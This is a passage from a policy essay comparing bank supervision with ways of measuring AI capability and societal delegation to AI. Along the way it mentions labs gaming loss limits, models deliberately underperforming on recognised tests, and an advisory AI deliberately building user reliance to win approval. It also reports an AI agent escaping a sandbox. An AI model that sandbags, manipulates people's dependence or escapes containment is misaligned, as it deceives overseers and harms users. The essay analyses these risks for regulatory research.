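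The cause of the change is uncertain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suspects that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied a two-year backlog of ordinary research at once. If so, the fast pace may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small sample of text.

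### Whether labs could share a limit on loss

Labs divide text into tokens differently, and this affects the loss. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with logarithms that add up to −12 for both. If one lab's system splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other's into 15, the losses are 1.2 and 0.8. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. OpenAI researchers replied that nobody had proposed such a comparison and that adjusting for the difference was easy. They are probably right, since dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens solves most of the problem. The labs would also need a shared sample of text, because each now uses its own. The Basel negotiators settled similar disputes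 about definitions by compromise.

Gaming is harder to deal with. To look safer, a bank has to overstate its capital by misstating an asset or a debt, but a lab that wants to stay under a limit has to make its model look worse at prediction, which it can do without falsifying anything. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model assigns every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable.

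A subtler version would also work. Suppose a symbol makes up 1 percent of the text and a lab's model predicts it almost perfectly. If the lab trains the model to give that symbol a probability of about 1 in 22,000 instead, the loss rises by 10 on each occurrence and by 0.1 on average, which would undo two thirds of the progress since GPT-4. An auditor might catch a trick this crude. Manheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known set of text would be easy.

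The objection with the most evidence concerns the later stages of training. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. This can make a model much more capable with almost no change in its pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, written by its chief science officer. It compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own index of general capability, which *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports as follows.

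| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it can do but not the most.

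A limit on loss alone would also push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Labs could also keep improving their algorithms under the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, warns that this progress would accumulate and might escape the limit all at once, for example if another country stole it.

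Ivanov uses 19 open-weight models to estimate how much AI progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models (margin of error 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds at the leading labs, a limit on loss would slow progress by about half at most. That could still be worth having, but the effect might be smaller because labs would put more effort into the kinds of training that the limit does not cover.

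### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Kaplan's scores come from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed to combine many tests into a single number. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that it uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing. In a common form of the theory, a model's chance of success on a test is:

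Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

Here a is the model's ability, d is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Epoch estimates the abilities and difficulties together from a large table of results, so a model doesn't have to take every test, and easy older tests can be on the same scale as today's hardest ones.

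The index captures progress that pretraining loss misses. Mowshowitz notes that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Yet *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that the index began rising about twice as fast in the middle of that period, around the time labs introduced models trained to reason at length.

However, the index is a poor unit for adding things up because its scale has no natural zero. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. It would therefore be meaningless to add two models' scores of 127 to get 254, or to calculate a ratio like capital over assets. Labs would also have to agree on which tests to include. Anthropic's version relies mostly on its own tests, and according to *Epoch AI*, from the same notes, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable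 with Epoch's public ones. A lab could train a model to do well on the tests, and Mehta cites evidence that models can deliberately do badly on tests they recognise.

Kaplan proposes combining a capability score with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the labs would verify all three. This combination lacks the simplicity of a common unit, and each of the single units lacks something that capital has.

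| Unit | Supervisors can add it up | A second party records it | An identity ties it to other figures | The firm can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Yes, apart from double counting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training compute | Yes | If the lab rents its computers | Roughly, from model size and text | Yes |
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | Only on paper, since its weights are relative | Only the compute part | No | Yes |
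| Pretraining loss | No | No | No | Yes, even without changing ability |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No | Outsiders can rerun public tests | No | Yes |

Compute comes closest to capital, but it also has the loosest connection to what a model can do.

### Capability and delegation

Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out most of what matters for structural AI risk. That risk depends on delegation, and people can delegate more without any model becoming more capable. If every lab stopped training new models tomorrow, the regulator's figures for the best model's compute, loss and capability score would stay the same. Companies and governments would still find new uses for the models they had, dismiss the staff who used to do the work and close the courses that trained their successors. Human influence could continue to decline for years.

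A model can also break records without anyone outside the lab depending on it. Faisal reports that the lowest loss on Anthropic's curve belongs to a model that the company uses internally and has not released. No hospital or tax office relies on this model yet, but under a capability limit it would be the most urgent case. That is sensible for some dangers, since a very capable model might escape its developer's control or help somebody build a weapon.

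Every unit in the table would give the same reading for two ministries that use the same model, even if one depends on it much more than the other. For example, one ministry might use the model to draft letters that clerks check and sign, while the other might let it decide benefit claims and have nobody left who knows how to decide them.

Capability still affects delegation somewhat. People have little reason to hand over a task that AI does badly, and the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe grows as AI gets better and cheaper. Limiting capability might therefore slow delegation and give institutions time to adapt. But the link is weak, because delegation also depends on prices, laws and how much people trust the system. For example, once a model is good enough to run a payroll office, a limit on better models does not prevent that model from replacing the staff.

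Two of the proposals partly measure delegation. Kaplan's figure for how much AI speeds up AI research would indicate how far the AI industry has handed over its own work. Mehta's reach factor measures how many users and systems a model could affect, but it counts a person who asks for recipes the same as a pharmacist who can no longer check a prescription without help. To distinguish between such users, a regulator would need to know what work each has handed over and whether anyone could take it back. The labs mostly don't have this information, but a hospital is better placed to know whether it still employs somebody who can do the work.

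## Seeing exposures: bank reporting and records of AI delegation

A bank must report what it stands to lose, on standard forms, to officials who can check the figures on site, but a hospital has no general duty to tell anyone whether its pharmacists could still work without AI, even if it knows.

### What a bank supervisor can see

American banks file a Call Report every quarter. It lists a bank's assets, debts, capital and income line by line, along with promises such as undrawn credit lines. Banks follow the same instructions, so a supervisor can add up, for example, all their loans on office buildings. Most of each report is public, and a bank that files a false one can face heavy fines.

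These totals do not show who would suffer if a particular borrower failed, so banks also report their large exposures. Under the Basel Committee's standard, a bank reports any exposure of at least 10 percent of its Tier 1 (best-quality) capital to one counterparty or a group of connected ones. It also reports its 20 largest exposures, whatever their size. An exposure usually cannot exceed 25 percent of Tier 1 capital. A bank with Tier 1 capital of 5 would therefore report a loan of 0.5 to a shipping company and could not lend that company more than 1.25. If six banks report loans to the same company, the supervisor learns of a common exposure that none of them could see alone.

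A firm's report can be checked against the other party's records. After Lehman's failure left officials unsure who would lose money on its derivatives, the G20 governments agreed in 2009 that firms should report such contracts to central databases. In the EU, both parties generally have to report, and the databases compare the two reports.

Bank examiners look at what the reporting forms leave out. American law requires regular on-site examinations, normally every 12 to 18 months, and the largest banks have examiners in their offices all year. Examiners can read loan files, internal models and board minutes, and a bank cannot refuse because the material is commercially sensitive. Banks have still concealed risks, for instance by moving them off the balance sheet, but supervisors start with a great deal of information.

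A comparable report on AI would list the tasks an organisation has delegated to AI systems, who supplies each system, what would go wrong if it failed, and whether anyone could take the task back. Several existing sources cover parts of this, but none covers all of it.

### Surveys of businesses and workers

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that 53 percent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent use it daily.

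Surveys like these cover the whole economy and every supplier of AI, which no company's own data can do. But like Mehta's reach factor, they count users and do not show how much each would lose without AI. This is like asking each bank whether it had ever lent to Lehman Brothers, but not how much. Even daily use is weak evidence of dependence, since someone who uses AI to tidy up emails could easily do without it.

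More detailed questions would help, but people are poor judges of how much AI does for them. Anthropic surveyed its staff about this for a February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. If employees of an AI company struggle to answer them, hospital clerks are unlikely to do better.

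### Usage logs

AI companies have records of how people use their products. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Such logs do not depend on anyone's memory, but they cover only one supplier and record only what happens in the conversation. They cannot show whether a colleague checked the code or whether the team could have written it without the tool.

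*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used logs of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to study whether conversations with AI could weaken people's control over their own lives. It defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals someone's true values, the study mostly measures the potential for each of these.

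The researchers had a small model discard irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rate the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if, for instance, the AI confirmed a delusion about a government plot, and severe potential to distort actions if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. Some users asked for the exact words of romantic messages, sent them almost unchanged, and came back for more.

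Severe cases were rare. Distortion of beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, and the other two kinds were rarer but each above 0.01 percent. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 percent would be about 76,000 conversations a day. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user's regret over a message that "wasn't me". They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and taken distorted actions in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never tell the AI.

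The rates vary by subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5 percent on health and less than 1 percent on software.

The reliability of the ratings is harder to judge. The larger model came within one level of human raters more than 95 percent of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

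The study has a more basic limitation as a measure of delegation. Software made up about 40 percent of the conversations and is probably where people have handed over the most work, yet its rates of disempowerment were among the lowest. This is because Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. In their example, sailors who forget how to navigate by the stars once they have GPS are not disempowered. That definition is reasonable for judging a single conversation, but a country in which no programmer could work without AI would be heavily exposed even if every programmer was happy with the results.

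One of the study's categories, users who depend on AI to function, comes close to measuring exposure. Severe cases, in which people say they cannot get through the day without AI, appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. This is a share of conversations, not of people, and one dependent person may have many conversations.

Separate data on user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 suggest that moderate and severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also rated these cases more favorably than the average conversation, so a regulator who waited for complaints would probably hear about few of them.

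### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies know most about the work they themselves delegate to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company as delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out measures of how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power among uses.

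*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains why Anthropic chose these metrics. The first should reveal a shift from AI that collaborates with researchers to AI that leads, for example by choosing the direction of research. The second matters because people are handing more work to agents, which in turn pass dozens of separate tasks to other agents. Anthropic included the third partly because outsiders can verify computing power more easily than most other inputs to research.

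OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. The rate varied by type of task, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

A success rate is a poor guide to how much people have delegated because it depends on which tasks they choose to hand over. If researchers start giving agents harder work, the rate can fall while delegation increases. OpenAI also reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Spending has some of the advantages of bank capital as a measure, because amounts can be added together and a customer's payment to an AI supplier appears in both parties' accounts. But AI gets cheaper every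 year, so a hospital could spend less on it while depending on it more.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends collecting several measures, such as how researchers divide their time and how companies split their research budgets between equipment and staff, because each has different weaknesses. It also suggests that companies could share the most sensitive measures only with governments or auditors. These proposals concern the AI industry. A company could use the same measures to study how its accountants use AI, but no developer publishes such figures for its customers' work.

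### An invited evaluator and a bank examiner

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and has compared them to the supervisors who sit alongside a bank's employees. METR carried out the first big trial of this idea at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with staff, studied internal data and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

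The public can see only part of the basis for this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

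The access was still valuable. METR had also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and one of its indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic considered the central estimate more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above 2 plausible. The difference mattered because a doubling was close to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which readers of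 the public version alone could not have checked.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should be independent and hold no shares in the company, and names SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. More evaluators would help with staffing, but they would all still work at Anthropic's invitation.

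| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | Agreement with the company |
| Who sees the confidential evidence | A public authority | METR's own staff |
| Who decides what to publish | Mostly the authority | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| What can follow from a bad finding | Orders, fines or limits on business | Publicity |

American bank examination reports are confidential, so the public learns less about a bank's examination than it did about METR's work. But the main difference is that an examiner's agency can act on evidence the public never sees, whereas METR can only publish its conclusions and hope that people believe them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests as a partial remedy that Congress could subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

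Securities law already produces some disclosure, because companies that sell shares to the public must warn investors of important risks. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. But securities law protects investors, and growing dependence on AI is good news for an AI company's shareholders.

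### What the state laws cover

Three American states have passed reporting laws for developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, from 2028.

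The audits could give evaluators in Illinois a firmer legal position than METR had. But none of the three laws requires developers to report who relies on their models, for what, or how badly those users would fare without them. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Structural AI risk doesn't centre on a single incident, so a developer could comply fully while society's dependence on its models kept growing.

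The laws also apply to AI developers, who can't see how far their customers rely on AI. A developer can tell that a ministry sends it a million requests a day, but only the ministry knows whether its clerks read the answers. New York does collect some information from employers that use AI. Since 2025, it has asked those filing notice of mass layoffs whether automation is a reason for them. But an employer that lets staff retire and gives their work to AI has no layoffs to report.

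### Measuring the loss of influence directly

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for a whole society. For the economy, they would track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and its share of GDP, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital. For culture, they would track the share of widely consumed content that AI creates. For politics, they would track AI's part in lawmaking, the courts and the security forces, and how complex laws have become, since people lose some control over laws they can no longer understand.

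These measures track structural AI risk much more closely than a count of users does. Unsupervised spending looks the most practical to measure, because a company already records who approves its payments. Corporate decisions would be harder to count, because a manager who signs whatever AI recommends is formally the decision-maker, and companies would have good reason to report it that way. Most of the measures would also have to be compiled from records that individual organisations do not yet keep.

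A formal index for one person and one AI adviser comes from Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. The adviser can only talk, and the person is free to ignore it. The central quantity, ε, is the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one round of conversation to the next:

Next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades with disuse. Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone.

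The index compares what the person could have achieved alone at the start with what they can achieve now, judged by their original goals:

Disempowerment = displacement + channel loss − benefit of the advice

Displacement is the harm from the situation that past advice has already led the person into. Channel loss is the reduction in what they can now guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser does, because part of their behaviour follows the adviser. The last term subtracts the adviser's help, so the total can be negative.

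Oberman then shows when an adviser rewarded for approval would deliberately build reliance. In the numerical example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 immediately. It also raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round because people who rely on the adviser question it less. The adviser discounts each later round by a further 5 percent. For a message sent in the first round, the discounted gains total about 0.097 in a 15-round conversation and 0.102 in a 16-round one, so they exceed the initial loss only if the conversation lasts at least 16 rounds. If the relationship has no fixed end and reliance never fades, the adviser's best strategy with these figures is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice about 47 percent of the time.

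The adviser would pass a safety check at launch, when ε is zero, and no single message afterwards would break the rule. The figures are invented, but the point does not depend on them. A one-off check cannot limit something that the product itself keeps changing. This is a reason to use repeated reports like those from banks rather than rely on tests before a model's release. Oberman finds that a fixed cap on ε would limit the channel loss and that frequent memory resets would remove the incentive to build reliance, but neither would undo displacement.

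No regulator could calculate the index today, because it requires knowing what each person would have done without advice. The index also leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own, and skills that fade with disuse. Oberman stresses that its guarantees apply to one relationship, not to a society, where the people enforcing any cap would be using AI themselves.

### Hidden or unrecorded

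A reporting duty works when somebody already has the information but hasn't recorded it. This seems to be true of much of the delegation to AI inside organisations. For example, a benefits office knows which system recommends its decisions, can count how often clerks change a recommendation, and has invoices that should match its supplier's accounts.

The EU already collects similar records from banks. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support critical functions, firms must record how hard the supplier would be to replace and whether they could bring the work back in-house. The same questions could be asked outside finance with little change, and a government could start with its own ministries.

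Other delegation is hidden, so a form would do less to reveal it. AI companies guard the details of their research from competitors, so an official with legal access would learn more than one relying on a questionnaire. Employees may use AI without telling their employer, who then cannot report it. The kind of private reliance that Sharma and colleagues studied is visible only in people's conversations with AI, which few people would want a regulator to read.

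Sometimes even the organisation itself does not know that it depends on AI. If an office's clerks approve every recommendation an AI system makes, they may agree with each one or may have stopped reading them, and the records look the same either way. The office could find out by inserting a few wrong recommendations and counting how many the clerks catch, much as airports add fake images of weapons to luggage scans to test their screeners. A regulator could require offices to report the result, but the offices would have to run the test first.

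## Setting thresholds without past crises

Even if offices reported how many planted errors their clerks caught, a regulator would still have to decide how low that figure could fall before an office had to act. Bank regulators set such thresholds using the levels their indicators reached before past crises. Structural AI risk has no past crises, so its regulators would need another way to choose the threshold.

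### How finance picks a number

Calibration starts with a list of crises. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) counts 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. A crisis usually qualifies if the banks are in serious distress and the government responds with at least three of six measures, such as freezing deposits, nationalising large banks, or lending banks more than 5 percent of what they owe to depositors and foreigners. These cut-offs, which Laeven and Valencia set by judgement, affect which cases count. Switzerland is not listed for 2023, when Credit Suisse failed, partly because the central bank's emergency lending reached only 4.5 percent. A second database, by Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor, covers fewer countries but goes back to 1870.

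The next step is to find something measurable that tends to happen before the crises on the list. In *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann test several candidates, including the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far lending has risen above its long-run trend. They count a warning as correct if a crisis follows within three years. Lowering the threshold catches more crises but produces more false alarms. The table uses invented figures for 20 crises and 400 quiet years. In the last two columns, a false alarm has a weight of 1.

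| Threshold | Crises caught | False alarms | Noise-to-signal ratio | Cost of mistakes if a missed crisis costs 10 | Cost of mistakes if a missed crisis costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 200 | 0.53 | 210 | 250 |
| 6 | 16 | 80 | 0.25 | 120 | 280 |
| 10 | 14 | 40 | 0.14 | 100 | 340 |
| 14 | 8 | 16 | 0.10 | 136 | 616 |

The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of quiet years with a false alarm divided by the share of crises caught. At a threshold of 10, it is 10 percent divided by 70 percent, or 0.14. Aldasoro and colleagues pick the threshold with the lowest ratio among those that catch at least two thirds of crises. Here they would pick 10, because a threshold of 14 misses more than half of the crises.

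The British data show how much a threshold can depend on one or two crises. A threshold of 9 percentage points would have warned of both British crises in the sample, in 1991 and 2007, but would also have raised some false alarms. A threshold above 11.5 would have missed the 2007 crisis, and one below 9 would only have added false alarms.

The two-thirds rule is a convention. The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm. In the table, a threshold of 10 is best if a missed crisis costs 10, but 2 is best if it costs 50. Aldasoro and colleagues say that nobody can measure this trade-off with any precision. *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012), an early draft of *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), reports that realistic assumptions about costs could justify caring almost entirely about missed crises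 or almost entirely about false alarms. Economists can still use the record of crises to compare indicators without agreeing on costs, by checking how each one performs at every possible threshold.

### What four quiet years rule out

None of this works without past crises. If the table had no crises, no threshold would miss any, and the threshold with the fewest false alarms would be so high that nobody ever crossed it. There would also be no way to tell a good indicator from a useless one.

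The absence of a crisis is still some evidence that crises are not very likely. If the probability of a crisis is the same every year, p, and each year is independent, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce such a run 5 percent of the time is:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Quiet years | Upper bound on the annual probability |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
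| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The general public has been able to talk to AI for four years, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At 95 percent confidence, four years without a crisis rule out only annual crisis probabilities above about 53 percent. Ruling out a probability above 1 percent would take about three centuries without a crisis.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is unlikely for a technology that changes this fast. Suppose the risk was 1 percent in the first year and doubled every year. The chance of getting through the first four years without a crisis would be 86 percent, but the risk would be 16 percent in the fifth year and 32 percent in the sixth.

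Financial economists make up for short records by pooling data across countries. If 100 countries each provided independent evidence, four years without a crisis would count as 400, and the upper bound on the annual probability of a crisis would fall to 0.75 percent. But countries that rely on the same few AI models don't provide independent evidence. Pooling makes more sense for small harms, such as a benefits office that can no longer do its own work, because there are thousands of offices and they use AI in different ways.

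A slow loss of human influence might not register as an event, because each year of the decline would look uneventful. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call disempowerment permanent once people have lost both their influence and any realistic way to get it back. By that definition, permanent disempowerment could happen at most once.

Drehmann and Juselius work out what a regulator should do when an indicator carries no information. The regulator should either always act or never act, and should always act if:

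Cost of the rule < probability of a crisis × share of the damage prevented × cost of a crisis

They point out that always acting amounts to a permanent minimum standard, such as a minimum capital requirement. For example, a rule that costs 1 a year and would halve the damage from a crisis that costs 100 is worth having when the annual probability of a crisis is above 2 percent. Four years without a crisis are consistent with probabilities above or below 2 percent, so the decision depends on other evidence. But the regulator does not need a precise probability, since two experts who put the risk at 5 percent and 40 percent should both support the rule.

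### Forecasts

Expert forecasts are the most obvious source for such a probability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. AI experts underestimated progress, though by less than the general public and superforecasters (people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events). In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though a full check of the result could take years. Todd himself expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September.

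A regulator could correct for forecasts that always err in the same direction. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. *AI 2027*, a scenario many people considered extreme, has been one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described.

However, forecasters did not make the same error about everything. Most correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far. The use of AI at work is closer to delegation, and there most expected AI to assist with 4 percent of tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7 percent. A regulator who had sped up every forecast to match progress in mathematics would have greatly overestimated the effect on jobs.

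To set a threshold for delegation, a regulator also needs a conditional forecast, such as how much influence people would lose if AI made half of the decisions on benefit claims. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. How well they answer conditional questions is still unknown. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that AI struggles with unprecedented events because it relies on past data. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on a type of event that has never happened, so the regulator would have to rely on a good record on other types of event.

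### Near misses and historical analogies

Near misses can show that an assumption behind a rule is wrong before a disaster does. Laeven and Valencia do not count the American bank failures of 2023 as a systemic crisis, because early intervention stopped the runs from spreading. But customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, nearly a quarter of its deposits. International liquidity rules have banks prepare for 30 days of stress, and supervisors learned that deposits can leave much faster than those rules assumed.

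The American nuclear regulator makes more systematic use of near misses. Since 1979 it has studied serious malfunctions and estimated the chance that each one would have led to reactor core damage. A malfunction with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts for much more than one with a 1 in a million chance. This lets the regulator track the risk without waiting for a meltdown.

AI has had near misses too. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for training. The escape is useful evidence about whether developers can contain their models, but it reveals little about how much society depends on AI. An outage at a large AI supplier would be more relevant. A government could record how many of its offices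 kept working and how many had to wait for the system to come back. Offices can postpone work for a few hours, though, so only a longer outage would show much about how they would manage without AI.

Historical analogies can suggest a threshold, but it wouldn't deserve much confidence. In the 1980s, the political economist Giacomo Luciani classed states as living on outside income if more than about 40 percent of their revenue came from oil or other foreign sources. A finance ministry could apply the same figure to taxes on AI companies. But the 40 percent was a judgement, and oil states still need their people's work. The analogy supports measuring how much a government relies on its people for revenue more than it supports any particular danger level.

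### Nuclear safety and climate stress tests

Nuclear regulators had to set standards before any large power reactor had suffered a serious accident. At first they required a plant to withstand a list of imagined accidents, such as a break in its largest cooling pipe, however unlikely each one was. Then the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the probability of a meltdown from the failure rates of individual parts. If a pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and so does its backup, both should fail together once in 10,000 times.

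The study estimated about one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. In 1978 a review found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The American regulator later adopted a goal of no more than one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima together account for five damaged cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide so far, or one in 4,000. This is not a fair test of the American goal, because the reactors differed in design and in how well people ran them, but it suggests caution about estimates built from the failure rates of individual parts.

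Multiplying the parts' failure probabilities is only valid if the parts fail independently. At Fukushima, one tsunami knocked out both the main and the backup power equipment of several reactors. Treating such failures as independent is the same mistake as assuming that house prices in different regions would not fall together.

Still, the method can produce a threshold without a past disaster. Suppose an AI system recommends the wrong decision on 1 in every 1,000 benefit claims, and clerks catch half of these errors. Then 1 claim in 2,000 gets a wrong decision. If the government wants no more than 1 in 10,000, clerks have to catch at least 90 percent of the errors, and the office can test this by planting errors in the recommendations. The estimate would be too optimistic if the clerks checked claims with the same AI model, because they would tend to miss the errors it made.

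This limits bad decisions, but it doesn't necessarily limit the loss of human influence. A ministry could make very few errors and still have nobody left who could change how it makes decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki break the path to permanent disempowerment into steps: people hand authority to AI, lose meaningful influence, and then lose the means to restore it. They stress that evidence for one step does not establish the rest, and decline to put a number on the whole path. Engineers could test thousands of pumps, but nobody has comparable data for the later steps.

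Financial supervisors run climate stress tests with scenarios but no past crises to calibrate against. In 2021 the Bank of England asked large banks and insurers to estimate their losses over 30 years under three scenarios: early action on climate change, late and abrupt action, and no further action. It announced in advance that it would not use the results to set capital requirements. The European Central Bank ran its own exercise in 2022 and found that about 60 percent of the banks had no proper system for climate stress tests.

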